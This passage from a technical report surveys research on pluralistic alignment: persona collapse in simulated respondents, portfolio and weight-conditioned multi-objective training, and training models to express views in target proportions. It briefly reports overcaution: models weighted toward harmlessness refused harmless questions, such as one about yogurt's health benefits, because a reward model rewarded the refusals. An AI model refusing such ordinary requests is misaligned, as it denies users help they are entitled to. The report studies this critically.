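| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.80 | 4.1 | 0.16 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.41 | 1.1 | 0.06 |

Every model with fidelity above 0.9 had a Cohen's d above 6. Xiao and colleagues compare this with personality differences between groups of people, which are usually 0.1 to 0.5, and with a convention that calls 2 "huge," but that is the wrong comparison for personas whose trait levels were chosen to be high or low. If real people's scores on a trait follow a bell curve and the people are split into three equal groups by score, the top and bottom groups differ by a Cohen's d of about 4.1, and the rank correlation between group and score is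 0.94.

So a population can match the most faithful model's fidelity and still have the same spread as humans. The high-fidelity models exaggerate that spread by a factor of roughly two to three, but high fidelity, as defined, doesn't require this.

The table gives even less support for a trade-off between fidelity and coverage. The least faithful model has the worst coverage, and fidelity and coverage are positively correlated across all eight models (0.63). Without MiniMax-M2-Her, the correlation falls to 0.11. Eight models are too few to establish a relationship in either direction.

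Training models for role-play did lower coverage in both of the lineages that Xiao and colleagues examined. It fell from 0.47 to 0.16 between Llama-3.1-8B and CoSER-Llama-8B, which has additional training on characters from literature. In the second lineage, it fell from 0.64 for Qwen3-32B to 0.56 after similar training, and to 0.38 for HER-32B, which also had reinforcement learning. (The middle model is the researchers' own approximation of a stage that HER-32B went through.)

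These results don't show that increasing fidelity reduces coverage either. In the first lineage, training reduced fidelity from 0.92 to 0.80 and also reduced coverage. In the second, fidelity barely changed. Learning to play characters from novels is also quite different from learning how ordinary people fill in questionnaires, so training on real respondents might have a different effect.

The human sample is also limited because it was entirely American, while the personas came from several countries. Xiao and colleagues expect that a worldwide sample would be harder to cover and would make the models look worse. That is plausible, but some personas may resemble people in India or Nigeria whom the American sample leaves out, and those matches don't count toward the coverage score.

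The study also excluded base models, because they do not reliably follow persona instructions, and did not test any of the leading proprietary models. It therefore cannot show that preference training causes persona collapse, or that the collapse is as severe in the best current systems.

### Why good guesses make a caricature

Even when a model makes the best possible guess about each person it simulates, the simulated population can exaggerate differences between groups. Suppose 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of another group of the same size would say yes to a question. If a model knows only which group a person belongs to, its best guess is yes for everyone in the first group and no for everyone in the second. It will be right 60 percent of the time, and no other rule based on group membership does better. But group membership explains all of the variation in the model's answers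 and only 4 percent of the variation in the real ones.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, found exaggeration of this kind in four models, including the proprietary Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They gave each model the demographic details of respondents to the American General Social Survey and the World Values Survey, and had it predict their answers. Political views explained about 10 percent of the variation in Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60 to 69 percent of the variation in the models' answers. The stronger models exaggerated at least as much as the smallest one.

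Those are among the most extreme cases. For the typical American question and demographic trait, the excess was only 3 to 10 percentage points, depending on the model and the format. Best guesses don't fully explain the excess, because some remained when the models gave a probability for each possible answer. The excess could still mislead someone who used the simulated answers to decide which group to target with a product or policy. The models made gaps between groups two to four times too large, and in half of the American cases they picked the wrong group as holding an attitude most strongly.

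The models guessed individuals' answers no better than a simple table Chen and colleagues built, which lists the most common answer among people with the same demographics. On the American questions, the best model matched the table's accuracy of 59 percent. On the international questions, the models were right 17 to 25 percent of the time when they gave a single answer, compared with 39 percent for the table.

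The models did much better at matching the overall share of each answer, especially when they stated probabilities. When they did so on the American questions, the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the human answers was at most 0.023 on a scale from 0 to 1. A developer who checked only the overall shares would conclude that the simulation worked.

Simulated groups can also differ in the wrong direction. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) reports that personas simulating Korean citizens matched the direction of a real difference between demographic groups in 49 of 110 comparisons and reversed it in 51. The personas' support for a position was off by an average of 29 percentage points.

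### Do richer profiles help?

Demographics are weak predictors of most people's opinions, so a model might do better with a fuller profile. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave a model each person's answers to more than 500 questions and had it act as that person's "digital twin." They then ran 19 new studies with the same people, who belonged to the panel that supplied Xiao and colleagues' human data.

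Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers was 0.20, compared with 0.15 for personas with demographics only and 0.08 when the model had no personal information. The fuller profiles therefore helped the model tell people apart, but they did not bring its answers significantly closer to the real ones. Average accuracy was 0.748 with full profiles and 0.746 with demographics alone, on a scale where 1 is perfect and random answers score 0.63.

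The twins were also too much alike, with a smaller standard deviation than the human answers for 154 of the 164 outcomes, according to *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026). This is compatible with the exaggerated group differences in the other studies, since simulated groups can be too far apart even when the members of each group hardly differ.

### Simulating people and serving them

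A model with persona collapse can still serve its users well. An anxious and disagreeable user does not need an anxious and disagreeable assistant, and a vegan who wants a recipe does not need a model that can fill in a personality test as a typical vegan would. Persona collapse matters most to researchers and companies that use models in place of survey respondents. It matters to other users only if the model relies on the same crude picture of a group when helping them.

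Tests with explicit personas may not show what users who fit those personas experience. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) compared six ways of conveying the same demographic information to a model, across 24 combinations of tasks and traits. The most natural method, which included conversations that real people had written, produced significant differences between demographic groups in 9 of the 24 combinations. At least one other method produced exactly the same differences in only 2 of those 9. A system could pass a test that states a user's age or gender outright and still treat people differently when it infers these traits from their messages.

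Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, compare the variety of human advice with what people want from an assistant. They collected 1,280 requests for advice from Reddit and classified the replies by style. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro gave supportive, reassuring replies 91 to 99.8 percent of the time. Human advisers did so 46 percent of the time and otherwise challenged the person, gave practical instructions, or were harsh or too indulgent. "Persona collapse" here concerns the style of the model's own replies, so it is a form of what this report calls default collapse.

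When Kumar and colleagues trained Olmo 3 7B to imitate the human replies, its range of styles became as wide as the human range. But 178 people with experience giving advice ranked the imitations above the original model's replies only about a quarter of the time, even when judging which reply would help more in the long run. Much of the new variety was cynicism or comfort that encouraged people to avoid their problems.

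The original model was not serving everyone well either. It offered a constructive challenge at least once in six attempts in only 8 percent of the situations that called for one. Guidance about the suitable style raised this to about 22 percent on a matched set of situations. The model's internal activations indicated the suitable style more accurately than its replies did. This points to a different failure from the one in Dierking and colleagues' recognition tests, because the model had information about what the situation required but often did not use it.

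Kumar and colleagues got better results when they used the human replies only to select a style and left the wording to the model. They trained the model on those of its own replies that came closest to the human style, then used reinforcement learning to improve the quality of its replies. A second group of 159 raters liked this version about as much as the original for immediate use and expected it to help people more in the long run, but they also thought its replies were more likely to do harm.

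## Can a few models, or one adjustable model, cover every preference?

A developer may be able to cover every preference profile with a few models, or with one model that adjusts to weights stated in the prompt. If a profile is a weight vector, there are infinitely many profiles, so no developer can train a model for each one. But most of those models would be nearly identical to models trained for similar weights. For example, a model tuned for weights of (0.70, 0.30) on helpfulness and harmlessness will usually suit someone whose weights are (0.72, 0.28).

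The table compares four approaches for two objectives. The GPU hours come from Lee and colleagues, who developed the single-model method MAESTRO and tested it on BeaverTails with eleven evenly spaced weight vectors. The figures for PALM, a method for building portfolios, come from a separate test by Kim and colleagues.

| Approach | Training runs | Models kept | GPU hours | What a new weight vector requires |
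|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model per weight vector | 11 | 11 | 101.94 | Another training run |
| Merged experts (Rewarded Soups) | 2 | 2 | 18.53 | Averaging the experts' parameters |
| Portfolio (PALM) | 6 to 13 | 3 | Not in this test | Choosing a model from the set |
| One model that reads the weights (MAESTRO) | 1 | 1 | 8.95 | Changing the prompt |

MAESTRO took about a tenth as long as separate training. The eleven separate runs averaged 9.27 hours each, so MAESTRO's single run took about as long as training for one weight vector. It saves time only because the run doesn't have to be repeated for each vector.

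### Merging separately trained experts

Rewarded Soups, published in 2023, merges models in the same way as the DPO soups described earlier. It trains one expert per objective, all from the same starting model, and the merged model for weights w is

θ(w) = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + … + w_Mθ_M,

where θ_m stands for all the parameters of the expert for objective m. For a user with weights (0.75, 0.25), every parameter of the merged model is three quarters of the first expert's value plus one quarter of the second's. This takes no further training, and it produces a model for any weight vector.

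The weakness is that the models in between are never trained. Lee and colleagues note that the method assumes behavior changes roughly linearly with the parameters, which may not be true of neural networks. In their test on harmlessness and helpfulness, the merged models had an average return of 0.98, compared with 1.32 for MAESTRO. For the worst-served weight vector, the returns were 0.29 and 0.76.

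Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compromise*, found a similar weakness when they tried to balance the same two objectives equally in Llama-3.1 8B. A language model judge gave the merged model an average score of 6.18 and their own method 7.49. A model trained for only one of the objectives scored 7.13, so the developer would have done better to use that model than the merged one.

A later variant, Bone Soups, trains its experts on mixed reward weights, such as (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7), so that the models being merged are closer together. It had a higher average return than Rewarded Soups in Lee and colleagues' test (1.12), but its front collapsed for some choices of mixture, including 0.6, which the original paper recommended.

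### Building a portfolio

PALM (short for Portfolio of Aligned LLMs) chooses a small set of models and guarantees how much any user can lose by having to pick from it. Let J_w(π) be the weighted reward of model π for weight vector w, minus any KL penalty, and let opt_w be the highest value that any model can reach. A set of models P is an (ε, δ)-approximate portfolio if, for every w, it contains a model π with

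J_w(π) ≥ (1 − ε) · opt_w − δ.

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, every user can find a model that gives them at least 90 percent of the best possible value. A positive δ allows a fixed loss in addition to the percentage loss. Nobody can compute the true optimum for a language model, so Kim and colleagues measure losses against what the developer's training procedure would have achieved for that weight vector.

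PALM begins by laying a grid over the weight vectors, with the points spaced by ratio. An evenly spaced grid fits lopsided preferences poorly. If the points were 0.1 apart, someone with weights (0.95, 0.05) might have to use the model for (0.9, 0.1), which doubles the weight on the second objective. To build its grid, PALM sets one weight to 1, lets each of the others take the values 0, α, α(1 + μ), α(1 + μ)² and so on up to 1, and rescales each vector to sum to one.

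For example, with α = 1/8 and μ = 1, the smaller of two weights can be 0, 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 or 1 times the larger. This gives nine points: (1, 0), (0.89, 0.11), (0.80, 0.20), (0.67, 0.33), (0.50, 0.50) and their mirror images. Lowering μ spaces the ratios more closely. The minimum α prevents there from being infinitely many points near zero.

Training a model for every grid point would give a valid portfolio but take a lot of compute. The second step, lazy search, trains a model only where the existing ones might not be good enough. For each grid point, PALM tracks the best score among its existing models and an upper bound on any model's score. It next trains a model for the point where the gap between the two most exceeds the tolerance, and it stops when every gap is within tolerance.

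Models trained for other preference weights can provide an upper bound on the best score for a given set of weights. Each model's score changes linearly with the weights, so the best score is a convex function of them. Between two sets of weights used in training, the best score therefore cannot rise above the straight line joining the scores at those two points.

Suppose training at (1, 0) gives a model with rewards (4, 1), and training at (0, 1) gives one with (1, 4). Each scores 4 at its own weights, so no model can score more than 4 at (0.5, 0.5). The two models score only 2.5 there, so PALM trains a third. If the third has rewards (3, 3), it scores 3. At (0.75, 0.25), halfway between the first and third points, the ceiling is then 3.5, and the first model already scores 3.25, which is 93 percent of that ceiling. Repeating the calculation for other weights shows that the three models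 reach at least 90 percent of the ceiling everywhere, so with a 10 percent tolerance the search can stop.

The last step, pruning, removes redundant models. PALM keeps the model that is good enough for the most grid points, then the one good enough for the most remaining points, and so on until it has covered them all. If a 25 percent loss were acceptable in the example, the model with rewards (3, 3) would be good enough for everyone, and pruning would discard the other two.

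Kim and colleagues prove that for d objectives the portfolio contains at most

d · (2 + (6/μ) · log(1/α))^(d−1)

models, with ε no greater than 2μ. (The bound on δ also depends on α and on the size of the rewards and penalties.) With μ = 0.1 and α = 0.01, that is about 557 models for two objectives and about 30 billion for five, and the guarantee still allows a loss of 20 percent plus δ. Each extra objective multiplies the bound by several hundred.

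Those numbers are useless as a forecast, because the bound counts grid points and ignores the savings from lazy search and pruning. They do mean that the proof alone doesn't guarantee a small portfolio when there are many objectives. The bound grows much more slowly if each user cares about only a few of them. For example, if there are 19 objectives and each user cares about two, PALM needs to cover only the 171 possible pairs.

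### How small are the portfolios in practice?

The next table gives the largest portfolio Kim and colleagues report for each of four tasks. The last three columns show the worst loss at any tested weight vector, as a percentage of the best value, for portfolios of the same final size.

| Task and objectives | Grid points | Models tried | Models kept | PALM | Evenly spaced | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
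| Math: brevity, helpfulness | 13 | 6–13 | 3 | 2.3% | 4.5% | 6.4% |
| Safety: helpfulness, harmlessness | 25 | 8 | 4 | 0.04% | 1.0% | 53% |
| Assistant: helpfulness, harmlessness, humor | 61 | 14 | 6 | 0.0% | 1.0% | 26% |
| HelpSteer: four qualities of a response | 14,911 | 11–12 | 5 | 6.8% | 14.6% | 41% |

Three to six models were enough to keep the worst loss below 7 percent. Lazy search saved the most training on HelpSteer, where it avoided 99.9 percent of the possible runs. On the math task, it avoided only 20 percent on average, and one of the five searches trained a model for every grid point. In the safety and assistant tasks, the "models" are settings for mixing ready-made experts while they generate text, so trying another one required no training.

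Evenly spaced weights were a decent alternative in several cases, but they could fail unexpectedly. On the assistant task, three models with evenly spaced weights had a worst loss of 5.0 percent, while five had a worst loss of 13.7 percent. The researchers had drawn the five at random from six grid points, and the one they left out was probably important.

The comparison somewhat favors PALM, which could choose its models from a larger set, while each alternative was given only as many models as it kept. Kim and colleagues therefore also ran PALM's search and pruning on an evenly spaced grid. On the safety task, this version did exactly as well as PALM with four models, so the ratio-based grid added nothing there. It did far worse with two models, and it also did worse on HelpSteer at the larger sizes.

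Equal spacing can add a redundant model, as one example from the safety task shows. Asked "Is it wrong to kill rabbits for fun?", the model for (1, 0) answered that it depends on your perspective, and the model for (0, 1) answered that it is not wrong. The evenly spaced portfolio added a model for (0.5, 0.5), which gave nearly the same answer as the second one, plus some garbled text. PALM instead chose (0.70, 0.30), and that model answered that killing animals for fun is generally considered wrong, which a user could hardly have predicted from the answers at (1, 0) and (0, 1).

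PALM aims to cover every possible weight vector, including many that no real person may have. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) instead defines a portfolio as a set of models that includes a good enough one for a required share of users or data points. A developer who requires coverage of 95 percent of users instead of everyone might need fewer models, but the 5 percent left out could all belong to the same minority.

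### One model that reads the weights

MAESTRO puts the weights into the prompt as ordinary text, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful," followed by a short description of each objective. It then trains the model by reinforcement learning, scoring each response by the weighted sum of its rewards.

The developer must choose which weight vectors to train the model on. Earlier methods drew them from a fixed distribution, but Lee and colleagues found that the right distribution depends on the objectives. Training mostly on balanced weights gave the model a good range of trade-offs between harmlessness and helpfulness, but for humor and helpfulness that range collapsed, and lopsided weights worked better. A developer would not know this before training, and the weights the model handles poorly can change as it improves.

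Maximizing the average return can also sacrifice preferences that are hard to serve. Suppose 90 percent of the sampled weight vectors are easy to serve and 10 percent are hard. A change that adds one point to the return for each easy vector and subtracts one point for each hard one raises the average by 0.8 points, so training favors it, even though the worst return falls by one point.

MAESTRO replaces the average with a max–min objective:

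max_θ min_a E_{w ~ Dir(a)} [J_w(π_θ)].

θ stands for the model's parameters, and Dir(a) is a Dirichlet distribution over weight vectors, where a contains one number a_i per objective. Large values of a concentrate the distribution in one area, and values below 1 push it toward the extremes. Training adjusts θ to raise the expected return, while an adversary adjusts a to lower it.

Each round of training has two parts. First, the model answers eight prompts with weights drawn from the current distribution, and the adversary estimates g_i, the effect of each a_i on the expected return. It then updates

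a_i ← a_i · exp(−η g_i),

where η sets the step size. If responses generated with a high weight on humor score below average, g_i for humor is negative, so a_i rises and high humor weights become more common. In the second part, the model trains on 64 prompts with weights from the updated distribution. The adversary compares responses by their approximate rank within the batch, so that a reward measured in larger units doesn't dominate.

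The adversary picks a distribution over weight vectors rather than the single worst one, so the model trains on a range of nearby vectors in each round. If the adversary picked only the worst vector, the model would train on one case at a time, and that case would change abruptly from round to round.

One drawback is that the adversary selects for low returns even when they are unavoidable. In the earlier example of correct steering, it would concentrate training on the balanced user, whose return is the lowest but cannot be improved, when training might do more good elsewhere.

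### Does joint training match separate training?

In Lee and colleagues' five-seed comparison on BeaverTails, MAESTRO did much better than every other method. For humor and helpfulness, its hypervolume was 8.87, compared with 6.98 for Bone Soups and 5.54 for Rewarded Soups. Its worst return was 1.08, compared with 0.67 and 0.35.

That comparison doesn't include the models trained separately for each weight vector. Plots comparing MAESTRO with those models show its front matching or exceeding theirs on both BeaverTails and HH-RLHF. A separately trained model serves only one weight vector, so in principle it should do at least as well as a shared one. If the shared model does better, the separate models probably had not reached their best performance within one pass through the data. MAESTRO's prompts also describe the objectives, which may give it an advantage. When the researchers removed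 the descriptions, its range shrank at the extremes.

The results were closer on summarization, where MAESTRO had a hypervolume of 1.478 and Bone Soups had 1.470, a difference far smaller than the variation between runs. Bone Soups had a better average return and a better worst return.

In a second summarization test, with a different reward model for summary quality, MAESTRO gave nearly the same responses for all weights, and the separately trained models varied only slightly more. This is probably because the two objectives conflicted so little that one good summary could satisfy nearly everyone. The reward models for summary quality and faithfulness put a pair of responses in the same order about 44 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected by chance, compared with only 26 percent for the harmlessness and helpfulness models.

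Training with MAESTRO also seems to teach a model something general about following stated weights. After training on one pair of objectives, the model covered four to five times the range of the untrained model on the other pair, with only the prompt changed. The results also depend on how steerable the starting model is. MO-ODPO, an earlier method with a similar prompt format, produced collapsed fronts when Lee and colleagues rebuilt it on Llama-2 7B, although its developers had reported a wide front with a larger model and longer training.

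*Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) addresses the same problem by rewarding a single model for giving recognizably different responses to different weight vectors. This discourages collapse, but the responses also have to match each user's preferences, since they would be just as easy to tell apart if the model swapped them between users.

### Rewarding progress along the front

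Lu and colleagues use hypervolume as a training signal and not only as a test. After each training step, their method evaluates the model and calculates ΔHV, the amount by which the new result would increase the hypervolume of the best results so far. It then multiplies the next step's rewards by

0.5 + 1.5 · tanh(ΔHV).

The multiplier is 0.5 if the model has made no progress and approaches 2 if it has made a lot. The developer's weights on the objectives stay fixed.

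Researchers trained Qwen3-8B to give accurate, short and clear answers to math problems, using three learning algorithms and three sets of weights for these objectives. In four of the nine combinations, the model did better on average on all three objectives than it did after ordinary training with the same weights. In one of these four, accuracy rose from 83.2 to 85.0 percent while answers became 12 percent shorter and slightly clearer. In the other five combinations, at least one objective got worse.

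This method produces one model for one set of weights, so it isn't an alternative to MAESTRO or PALM. It rewards the hypervolume of a front made up of successive versions of that model, and most users would never see those versions.

### Which objectives need separate settings?

If two objectives improve together, users who weight them differently can share a model. Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, tested whether developers can tell in advance when this will happen. They used multi-objective DPO (MODPO), which trains a model on comparisons for one objective, here always helpfulness, and brings in the second through a reward model. Ordinary DPO makes the quantity βd large, where d is how much more training has raised the log probability of the preferred response than that of the rejected one, and β is the strength of the KL penalty. MODPO instead makes

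z = (βd − (1 − w) · m) / w

large, where w is the weight on helpfulness and m is the preferred response's lead on the second objective. If the more helpful response is also ahead on the second objective, m is positive, and the model must learn to favor that response more strongly. If it is behind, a weaker preference is enough, and at low w the model may learn to favor the other response. Each value of w requires its own training run.

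The researchers took two measurements before this training. The *conflict rate* is the share of response pairs on which the two objectives favor different responses. The *reference correlation* shows whether the reference model's better responses on one objective also tend to be better on the other. If the conflict rate is low and the correlation is high, both objectives should be able to improve together.

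| Second objective | Correlation | Conflict rate | Weights at which both improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer: correctness | 0.98 | 3% | All 5 |
| HelpSteer: coherence | 0.91 | 7% | All 5 |
| HelpSteer: complexity | 0.10 | 20% | 2 of 5 |
| HelpSteer: longer responses | −0.16 | 23% | 1 of 6 |
| HelpSteer: shorter responses | 0.16 | 77% | None of 6 |
| UltraFeedback: honesty | 0.85 | 18% | None of 5 |
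| UltraFeedback: instruction-following | 0.88 | 16% | None of 5 |
| UltraFeedback: truthfulness | 0.81 | 19% | None of 5 |

The measurements worked well on HelpSteer, a dataset with human ratings. Correctness and coherence improved together with helpfulness at every weight, even when helpfulness's weight was only 0.1. Brevity traded off against helpfulness, so low weights on helpfulness gave short answers and high weights gave more helpful ones. Cases between these two patterns were less clear. For complexity, Tsoi and Dönmez count a joint improvement at two weights, but the average helpfulness score also rose very slightly at the other three.

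On UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 supplied the ratings, the measurements failed. All three correlations were high, yet the score on the second objective fell at every weight. The trained models had become long-winded and repetitive. On instruction-following, for example, the average response grew from 234 words to as many as 972, and 97 percent of responses repeated a four-word sequence.

The researchers then generated new responses from the same models with a penalty on repetition. Responses became less than half as long, and the average UltraFeedback scores rose by 0.12 to 0.14, while the HelpSteer scores barely changed. When the reference model had the same penalty, honesty and instruction-following now improved together with helpfulness at every weight, as expected from the measurements. Truthfulness still fell at every weight, so repetition cannot explain the whole failure.

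Tsoi and Dönmez suggest that GPT-4's ratings correlate more strongly with length than the human ratings do, which would teach a model to write too much. HelpSteer also has a separate rating for verbosity, so length is less likely to affect its other ratings. This explanation is plausible, but two datasets are not enough to show that AI labels in general cause the problem. The experiments also used different starting models and numbers of training steps. The repetition penalty changed the wording and content of the responses as well as their length, so the higher scores could reflect better responses or a scorer that gives repetitive text lower scores.

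They also retrained the reward model for the second objective using only the conflicting pairs. For instruction-following, this moved the results toward a trade-off but did not fully produce one, so the conflict rate alone does not determine the outcome. They advise training one model for objectives that reinforce each other, since users don't need to choose between correctness and helpfulness. They also advise checking for long or repetitive responses before treating an apparent conflict as real.

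### Filling the gaps between trained models

In a second study, Tsoi and Dönmez tested how well existing models can be reused for new preference weights. They trained models for helpfulness and harmlessness at w = 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, then tried to match models trained directly at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. One method uses the nearest trained model. The other averages the parameters of the two neighboring models, as Rewarded Soups does with its experts, but the neighbors are much closer together.

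| Method | Average difference in helpfulness | Average difference in harm score |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest of six models | 1.06 | 2.32 |
| Nearest of three models (w = 0, 0.5, 1) | 2.01 | 2.79 |
| Merging two neighbors | 1.11 | 1.18 |

The averages exclude w = 0.5 because it is already one of the three models. Across the six trained models, helpfulness ranged over 10.7 points and the harm score over 15.6, so merged models differed from directly trained ones by about a tenth of the range on average. Tsoi and Dönmez could not detect a difference from direct training in five of the ten comparisons for merging, compared with two of ten for the nearest of six models.

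These differences can favor the merged model. The gap at w = 0.9, for example, includes a helpfulness score 2.06 points higher than the directly trained model's. The directly trained models at 0.1, 0.7 and 0.9 were each less helpful and more harmful than one of their neighbors, and the one at 0.3 was worse on both measures than the merged model. Each model was trained only once, so some of the apparent failure to match direct training may come from unlucky direct training runs.

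The study used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of additional parameters, so storing a model for each of many weights takes little space. Training them all and checking that each behaves acceptably still takes a lot of compute and effort, which is a good reason to prefer a small portfolio even when storage is no problem.

### What the methods take for granted

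All of these methods treat the reward functions as given, so any mistakes in them carry over to the models. In Lee and colleagues' tests on HH-RLHF, models with a high weight on harmlessness refused to answer harmless questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The harmlessness reward model used in training rewarded these refusals, while a different one penalized them. A user who wants a cautious assistant that still answers such questions can't get one by changing the weights. Weighted sums can also miss balanced outputs even when the rewards are right, as explained earlier.

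The tests also involve few objectives. Tsoi and Dönmez used two, and Lee and colleagues and Lu and colleagues used up to three. Kim and colleagues built portfolios for four of HelpSteer's 19 reward dimensions and found only moderately larger losses when they tested those portfolios on all 19. However, half of the 100 test vectors put all their weight on the four chosen dimensions, and 40 more came from a distribution that spreads the weight fairly broadly. The test therefore gives little evidence about how well the portfolios serve someone who cares mainly about one of the other 15.

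The last assumption is that users know their weights and what those weights will produce. Tsoi and Dönmez found that the same weight can lead to quite different behavior depending on the training data and how the model generates text. Kim and colleagues suggest letting people choose from a portfolio of models after seeing example responses. This is practical with three to six models, and people find it much easier to judge answers than numerical weights.

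Developers can also infer what users want from their choices. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) fits a separate reward model to each user's comparisons between pairs of behaviors, then produces a policy for that user, so nobody has to state any weights. But every new user must first supply enough comparisons. Kim and colleagues warn that such data can be expensive and noisy, and that people's preferences may change after the developer collects it.

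## Can a model be trained to express views in the right proportions?

Portfolios and adjustable models help only users who have chosen a setting. Everyone else gets the model's default, which may express a single view. Several research groups have therefore tried to train models whose answers express different views in set proportions, such as the share of people who hold each view. The proportions can come from the developer, annotators' votes or records of how individuals answer.

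### Adding a target to preference training

A developer could protect minority views by training less, but the model would then also lose the benefits of preference training. Dierking and colleagues instead keep the usual objective and add a *pluralism target* q, which states how often the answers to a prompt should express each view. If p is how often the model actually expresses each view, training should maximize

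E[r(x,y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref), subject to KL(p ‖ q) ≤ ε,

where ε is the tolerance. In practice it is easier to subtract a second penalty, κ · KL(p ‖ q), and let κ set how strictly the target applies. (The paper writes 1/β for λ and 1/η for κ.)

Dierking and colleagues prove that the target changes only how often each view appears. Within a view, responses keep the relative probabilities that ordinary preference training would have given them. Suppose a model with ordinary training would give one response favoring view A 66 percent of the time, another favoring A 22 percent of the time, and one favoring view B 12 percent of the time. If the target is an exact 50–50 split, the B response rises to 50 percent and the A responses fall to 37.5 and 12.5 percent, so the first A response is still three times as likely as the second.

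The penalty for moving away from the ordinary optimum is λ times the divergence from it. The proof splits this divergence into two parts, one from how often each view appears and the other from the choice of responses within each view. The target restricts only the first part, so the second is zero for the best model.

With the penalty version, the best frequencies are a weighted geometric average of the ordinary ones, p*, and the target:

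p(s) ∝ p*(s)^(1−a) · q(s)^a, with a = κ/(κ + λ).

In the earlier case, 55 percent of annotators prefer answer A and the reference model gives each answer half the time. If the target is also 55 percent, A's share after training is as follows.

| KL penalty | No target | κ = 0.1 | κ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.1 | 88% | 75% | 59% |
| λ = 0.05 | 98% | 81% | 59% |
| λ close to 0 | Nearly 100% | 90% | 60% |

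When λ = κ = 0.1, a = 1/2. The odds of A are 7.44 without a target and 1.22 in the target, so the resulting odds are √(7.44 × 1.22), or about 3.0, which is a probability of 75 percent.

As the KL penalty weakens, the odds of A now approach (0.55/0.45) · e^(gap/κ), where the gap is A's lead over B in reward. B therefore always keeps some share, but that share can be small. If A's reward were 2 points higher than B's instead of 0.2, B would end up with 10 percent even at κ = 1.

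### Stance-distribution matching

The practical method, *stance-distribution matching* (SDM), estimates p from samples. For each update, the model writes eight responses to each of eight prompts. A judge model, GPT-5.6-Luna, identifies beforehand which prompts engage the value dimension for which the target is set, then places each response to those prompts on a seven-point scale between the two opposing views. A running tally of roughly the last 256 usable responses is the estimate of p.

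Each response then earns log q(s) − log p(s) on top of its ordinary reward, where s is the response's position on the scale. If the target for a position is 25 percent and the recent share is 5 percent, a response there gains 1.6 points. If the target is 17 percent and the recent share is 40 percent, the response loses 0.9 points. Incoherent or off-topic responses get a fixed penalty, so the model can't improve its score by writing nonsense.

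Dierking and colleagues tried to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to express views in target proportions in two runs. The first rewarded competition over care and set a target for views on hierarchy. The share of default answers favoring competition rose from 43 to 97 percent, while divergence from the hierarchy target fell from 0.58 to 0.24. The second rewarded indulgence over restraint and set a target for views on individualism. Divergence from that target fell from 1.12 to 0.67. Many questions about individualism also involved indulgence, so the two goals partly conflicted.

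These results are encouraging but preliminary. The researchers compared the trained models with the starting model, not with a model trained with the same reward but no target. The same judge supplied the training signal and the final ratings. Both targets were invented, and neither gave any share to the middle of the scale, where the judge puts responses that give both sides real weight or take no position. In the second run, most of the improvement came from reducing such responses from 24 to 14 percent. Some of the lost responses may have been what an Overton-pluralistic model should write. A developer could avoid this by giving the middle a share of the target.

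### One draw, and whose target?

A user who asks once sees only one answer from the distribution. As the car-free streets example showed, drawing answers at random in the right proportions can give fewer users an answer that matches their view than always giving the most popular one.

Dierking and colleagues reply that the proportions should hold across all the prompts that raise a value question, not across repetitions of one prompt. SDM therefore pools its tally over prompts. If answers were independent, someone who asked ten such questions would have an 89 percent chance of meeting a view with a 20 percent share at least once. But pooling lets the model favor one side on every question about streets and the other side on every question about schools, so everyone who asks about streets still gets the same answer. The theorem doesn't cover the pooled version either. A simpler reply is that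 the model should draw at random only when it knows nothing about what the user wants. A resident who asks for the case for C should get it, and one who asks for an overview should get all three plans.

Someone also has to list the views and assign the shares, and survey percentages are only one way to set them. In their review of social choice, the theory of collective decisions, Halpern and colleagues describe *maximal lotteries*, an older rule that also randomizes. If one response is drawn from each of two distributions and people vote between them, a maximal lottery is a distribution that no other distribution beats. In the streets example, A ties with B and both beat C, so a maximal lottery can mix A and B in any proportion but never includes C, even though 20 percent of residents rank C first and a proportional target would give it that share.

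Ordinary preference training also involves such a choice. Outsiders can at least criticize a written target if the developer publishes it. Dierking and colleagues leave open how developers should choose a target.

Popularity is a poor guide on factual questions, and the defense on this point is incomplete. The theory applies targets only to prompts that people could reasonably answer from several perspectives. But the judge that selects prompts for SDM is asked whether people at the two ends of a value scale would tend to answer differently. That test could let through questions that depend on evidence, such as whether a vaccine is safe or whether harsh sentences deter crime, because people's answers may well follow their values. The problem didn't arise in the experiments because every prompt came from a set of value questions. A deployed system would need a separate check for questions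 that evidence can settle.

### Learning the proportions from votes

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, learn the proportions from annotators' choices, without needing to know who made which choice. They replace the single reward function with an *ensemble*, a set of reward functions r₁, …, r_k with weights c₁, …, c_k that sum to one. The share of the ensemble that prefers response y₁ to y₂ is

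p̂(x, y₁, y₂) = Σ_j c_j · 1[r_j(x, y₁) > r_j(x, y₂)].

If p*(x, y₁, y₂) is the share of people with that preference, the ensemble is *ε-pairwise calibrated* when the average of (p̂ − p*)² over prompts and pairs of responses is at most ε.

In the streets example, 50 percent of residents prefer A to B, 65 percent prefer A to C and 80 percent prefer B to C. A single reward function that ranks the plans A, B, C implies that all residents hold each of these preferences. Its average squared error is 0.14, and no other single function does better. Adding a second function with the reverse ranking, and weighting the first at 0.65 and the second at 0.35, cuts the error to 0.015.

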